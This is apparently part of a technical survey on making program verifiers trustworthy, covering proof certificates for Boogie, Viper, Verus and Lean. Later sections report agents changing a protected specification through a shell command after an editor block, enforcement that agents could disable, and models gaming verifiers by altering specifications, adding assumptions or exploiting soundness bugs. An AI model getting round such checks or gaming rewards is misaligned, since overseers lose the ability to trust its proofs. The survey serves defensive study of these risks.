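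**Removing assignments.** Boogie gives a variable a new name at each assignment and turns the assignment into an assumption about the new name. Take this program:

```
x := x + 1;
x := 2 * x;
assert x % 2 == 0;
```

Boogie's version is:

```
assume x1 == x0 + 1;
assume x2 == 2 * x1;
assert x2 % 2 == 0;
```

If x starts at 3, the original program sets it to 4 and then to 8. In the new program, x1 and x2 can start with any values, but the assumptions block every execution except the one with x1 = 4 and x2 = 8.

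This step needs a proof because a wrong assumption can rule out executions that the program really has. If Boogie used x1 again in the second line, the assumption would be x1 = 2\*x1, which holds only for x1 = 0. No execution starting from 3 would satisfy it, so the verifier would accept the false assertion that x ends as 0.

The Isabelle proof therefore tracks a set of states in the new program for each state of the original. After the first line, the set contains all states with x0 = 3, x1 = 4 and any value of x2. The second line leaves only those with x2 = 8. The set never becomes empty, so if the assertion fails in the original, it also fails in the new program. This argument holds only if no assumption restricts a name that an earlier one already restricted. The faulty version breaks this rule, so its certificate would fail.

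**Generating the formula.** In the example, the verification condition is that, for all x0, x1 and x2, the two assumptions together imply that x2 is even. Boogie also replaces its types with functions and axioms that the solver can process. The certificate constructs a mathematical meaning for these functions and proves that the axioms hold under it, so the axioms can't contradict each other.

Parthasarathy and colleagues tested their tool on 100 programs from Boogie's test suite that used only supported features or that they could easily rewrite to do so. The tool produced certificates for 96. For ten further programs of 22 to 76 lines, the certificates were about 40 to 90 times as long as the programs, and Isabelle took 19 to 53 seconds to check each one. Waiting that long would be a nuisance after every edit but is acceptable for a finished release.

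This kind of certificate doesn't prove that the solver's answer is correct, or that Boogie's first steps, such as replacing procedure calls with their specifications, are correct. It also doesn't prove the input program's axioms. If Dafny's translator produced contradictory axioms, the certificate would be valid but worthless, because it only shows that the program is correct where the axioms hold, and contradictory axioms can't all hold. The method doesn't support Boogie's maps, which translators commonly use to represent memory.

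### From Viper to Boogie

The translator into Boogie is also a substantial program. In *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers*, Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues (2024) put Dafny's translator at 17,200 lines and Viper's at 8,500. Viper is an intermediate language that several verifiers use, including Nagini for Python. The researchers extended the certificates to Viper's translation.

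The languages differ most in how they treat memory. A Viper method may read a memory location only if it has some permission for it and may write to it only with full permission. Boogie has variables but no built-in memory or permissions. For the Viper statement x.f := 5, the translator produces something like this:

```
assert Permission[x, f] == 1;
Memory[x, f] := 5;
```

If the translator omitted the assertion, a method could change memory that its caller assumes is unchanged. The certificate proves that if the Viper program can fail, the Boogie program can fail too. So if the Boogie program is correct, the Viper program is also correct.

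Viper's translator deliberately omits some checks. It checks once that a method's specification makes sense, for example that it refers only to memory for which it has permission, and doesn't repeat this check at each call, to save time. The translated call alone doesn't show that this omission is safe, so the Isabelle proof records which earlier check the omission depends on.

The tool generated a certificate for every Viper program in the evaluation, and Isabelle accepted them all without human help. But the supported part of Viper excludes loops and several features for describing linked data structures. The certificates also don't cover the solver or the translation from a language such as Python into Viper. For Dafny, the 17,200 lines remain in the trusted base, although Parthasarathy and colleagues designed the method so that others could adapt it.

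*Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast* (Wils and Jacobs, 2021) covers more steps for a much smaller language. Its version of VeriFast, a verifier for C, exports a proof for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). Coq proves the arithmetic itself, so the user doesn't have to trust VeriFast's solver. The theorem uses the definition of C from CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, so the guarantee extends to the compiled program. But the prototype accepts only programs with a single function and simple integer variables, such as one that counts down from 32,767 to 0.

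### What a solver can record

When a solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. A verifier needs the solver to show that no such values exist, and that result comes with nothing to inspect unless the solver also outputs a proof.

The earlier example of a trigger shows what such a record contains. The solver had to derive h(7) = 2 from a "for all" statement:

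| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For all x: f(x) > 0 and h(x) = 2 | Given |
| 2 | h(7) ≠ 2 | The negated goal |
| 3 | f(7) > 0 and h(7) = 2 | Step 1 with x = 7 |
| 4 | Contradiction | Steps 2 and 3 |

To check step 3, a program substitutes 7 for x. It doesn't need a trigger, because the solver has already chosen the term. Proof instability therefore doesn't affect whoever receives the certificate.

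The solver cvc5 can record its proofs in several formats. Carcara checks proofs in one of them, Alethe, and adds detail where the solver has skipped steps. Lean-smt rebuilds cvc5's proofs inside Lean, whose core program then checks them. According to Philipp, Carcara has not itself been proved correct and leaves some steps unchecked, while lean-smt covers only part of what the solver does.

Coverage matters because one unchecked step on the way to the contradiction leaves the answer unproved. With quantifiers, the instances are easier to check than the rewriting a solver does before it starts its search, which is often extensive. For example, a solver turns "for every x there is a y greater than x" into "g(x) > x", where g is a function that picks a suitable y. This is valid only if g is new to the formula. If the formula already had a function g that always returns 0, the rewriting would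 introduce a contradiction. A checker therefore has to handle all these rewritings, and solvers have a great many.

A certificate must also be about the right formula. Philipp gave the solver Sundance a file that states x = 1, withdraws it, and then states x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that x cannot be both 1 and 2. The proof was correct, but the file contained no contradiction. The checker therefore has to read the original file instead of relying on the solver's version of it.

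### Agents build the checkers

Philipp's project aimed to remove the solver from Verus's trusted base. Coding agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the rest.

The agents extended Z3 so that it writes a certificate whenever it reports a contradiction. If Z3 can't justify a step, it marks the step as a gap, and the check fails if the contradiction depends on that step. The agents then built two certificate checkers. They proved the first correct in Isabelle, and they wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus.

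Z3, which Verus relies on, also produces certificates while Verus verifies the Rust checker. The Isabelle checker can check almost all of them, which addresses the apparent circularity of using Verus here. A separate chain, built in Isabelle, handles the few formulas about individual bits. Another Isabelle-based program confirms that the last step of Verus's translation produced the right formula.

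The results cover 3,726 formulas from 20 Rust packages:

| Packages | Formulas certified | Time for Verus | Time for certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for answer-set programs | 1,944 of 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| Checker for SMT certificates | 1,394 of 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| Checker for propositional logic | 195 of 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 examples | 193 of 193 | 21 s | 26 s |

Answer-set programs are sets of rules that special solvers process. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of the formulas. Only one checker is available for the other 16, which concern individual bits.

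Excluding one package on which Verus was unusually slow, certification took about five times as long as verification in total. Philipp writes that the two take about the same time, which is true of the totals only when that package is included. The timings are rough because the laptop was also doing other work.

The perfect coverage is weak evidence about other people's code, because the packages are the project's own checkers, nine examples from Philipp's earlier tutorial, and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features. Verus's standard library, which the agents didn't write for the project, is a better test. Certification succeeded for 95.9% of its proof obligations and failed for 87, mostly because of nonlinear arithmetic and reasoning about real numbers.

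### What is still trusted

The project removes Z3 from the trusted base for every certified formula, but much remains:

- most of Verus's translation from Rust into formulas, and its standard library
- Isabelle's core and the compilers
- the specifications of the checkers, about 5,100 lines that a person has to review
- about 8,500 lines that read files and print results

Certificates don't help against the three soundness bugs in Verus, because Verus generates the wrong formula, Z3 proves it correctly, and the certificate passes. Philipp argues that his checkers are safe anyway, because a second checker that doesn't depend on Verus confirms every certificate. Ordinary Verus users have no such second checker.

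No human read the code that reads files and prints results. Early on, the agents tested it and found nothing wrong, but it had serious gaps. One deliberately altered version of a checker swapped the calls that report success and failure. Verus accepted this version, which then printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Verus now also has to prove that the program makes the call that matches the result.

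Independent reviews by other agents found further gaps. The formal description of Verus's intermediate language failed four of its six reviews, although the project's own program had reported complete success each time. In the fourth, a reviewer got a false formula certified by using a specially written name that two programs read differently.

Philipp also tested the project's defences by attacking them. The verified checkers rejected all five false proofs he tried, but the ordinary programs that enforce the rules failed more often. For example, the search for unproved assumptions missed `assume(false)` in a file with an unusual extension and an `external_body` marker split across two lines. Agents blocked from changing a protected specification with an editor could still change it with a shell command.

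Philipp fixed these gaps, but the programs that enforce the rules still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could disable them. Using separate accounts, as Strelbytska and colleagues' system does, would address this weakness. The agents also all belong to one model family, so the reviewers might miss the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the code.

### Proving programs inside Lean

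Another way to shrink the trusted base is to build the verifier inside a proof assistant. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses Velvet, a verifier built as a Lean library. Velvet programs have preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, much like Dafny programs. Lean has checked a proof that Velvet's verification conditions imply the program's correctness, so Velvet doesn't need a new certificate for each run.

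One example is a method that checks whether a number n is not prime by testing divisors from 2 upward until the square of the divisor exceeds n. For n = 13, it tests only 2 and 3. Velvet generates 15 verification conditions, and automatic tools, including an SMT solver, prove 14 of them. The remaining condition depends on the fact that a number with no divisor from 2 up to its square root has no larger divisor except itself. A person or a model can prove this in Velvet with an ordinary Lean proof, whereas a Dafny programmer would have to find annotations that lead the solver to it.

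The name "multi-modal" refers to this combination of automatic proof, hand-written proof and testing. Feng and colleagues have a language model write the specification, program and proof in stages. They report that this produces significantly more fully proved solutions than a system that uses only Lean's usual style of proof on the same budget. The size of the trusted base depends on whether the SMT solver gives Lean a proof, which Lean's core can check, or only an answer, which requires the solver to be correct.

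Larger projects can also use Lean. As Philipp describes it, Ho and colleagues verify Rust cryptographic code in Microsoft's SymCrypt library. A tool called Aeneas translates the code into Lean, and agents write the proofs. Some of these proofs run compiled code, as with native_decide, so part of the result depends on Lean's compiler. Aeneas also has to translate the code faithfully, just as Dafny has to when it translates programs into Boogie.

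Nor is Lean's small core free of bugs. In July 2026, developers fixed two soundness bugs in it:

- Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside Lean's core could use it to get any statement accepted. The separate checking tool that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs was not affected.
- Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. It relied on the second bug. Lean's developers fixed it one hour after someone reported the cause, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

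A third fault, outside the core, let Lean display a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how a security company found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

A small core is still easier to repair, and other people can write a second checker for the same proofs. Doing this for all of Dafny, Boogie and Z3 would take far more work.

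### Is a widely used verifier reliable enough?

Donaldson has spent years finding bugs in such tools but is "not fully sold" on the danger they pose. There is a good case for his view, since someone who wants to prove a correct program rarely writes the strange formula that triggers a solver bug. Even then, the program may still be correct. The defects Philipp found in Z3 involve features or settings that Verus doesn't use, and random testing found no soundness failure in Boogie.

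But this reasoning assumes that people write the proofs and aren't looking for faults. A model that keeps trying until the verifier accepts its output can end up exploiting one. If the program is wrong, no valid proof exists, so any proof that passes must use a loophole. Rare faults also matter more when a model makes many attempts. Di and colleagues' model wrote 43.2 million Verus programs for VeruSyn. If one in a million had been wrong and accepted because of a verifier bug, about 43 false proofs would have passed.

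A search can also turn a harmless bug into a dangerous one. Donaldson's tool Equifuzz tests checkers that compare hardware designs. It gives them complicated designs known to be equivalent to a simple one, such as one that always outputs 5. If a checker wrongly reports that the complicated design outputs 7, it has only rejected a true statement. But someone can then ask the checker to prove that the output is 7, and it may accept this false statement. Equifuzz found several soundness bugs in commercial tools, and asking a checker to prove its own wrong answer often worked.

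So far, the cheating observed in training has been simpler. Ma and colleagues penalise changed specifications and added assumptions, neither of which requires a bug in the verifier. The Lean cases show that current models can help people find soundness bugs, but they don't show that a model in training has exploited one on its own. However, as developers block the simpler methods, exploiting bugs becomes relatively more attractive. The checks for forbidden constructs wouldn't detect a model exploiting a bug like the three in Verus, because the file would contain nothing forbidden.

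For ordinary development, a widely used verifier is probably reliable enough, and a weak specification is the more likely problem. The verifier may not be reliable enough for training, or for software that attackers would have a reason to target. Running a second solver is an easy precaution in those cases, but it can't detect a faulty translation, because both solvers receive the same formula. Restricting models to the language features they need would leave fewer places for bugs. Certificates offer stronger protection against solver bugs. A developer who needs only one finished proof can certify that one and ignore the failed attempts, but in training every rewarded proof would need a certificate, because rewarding a false proof reinforces the model's use of the loophole.
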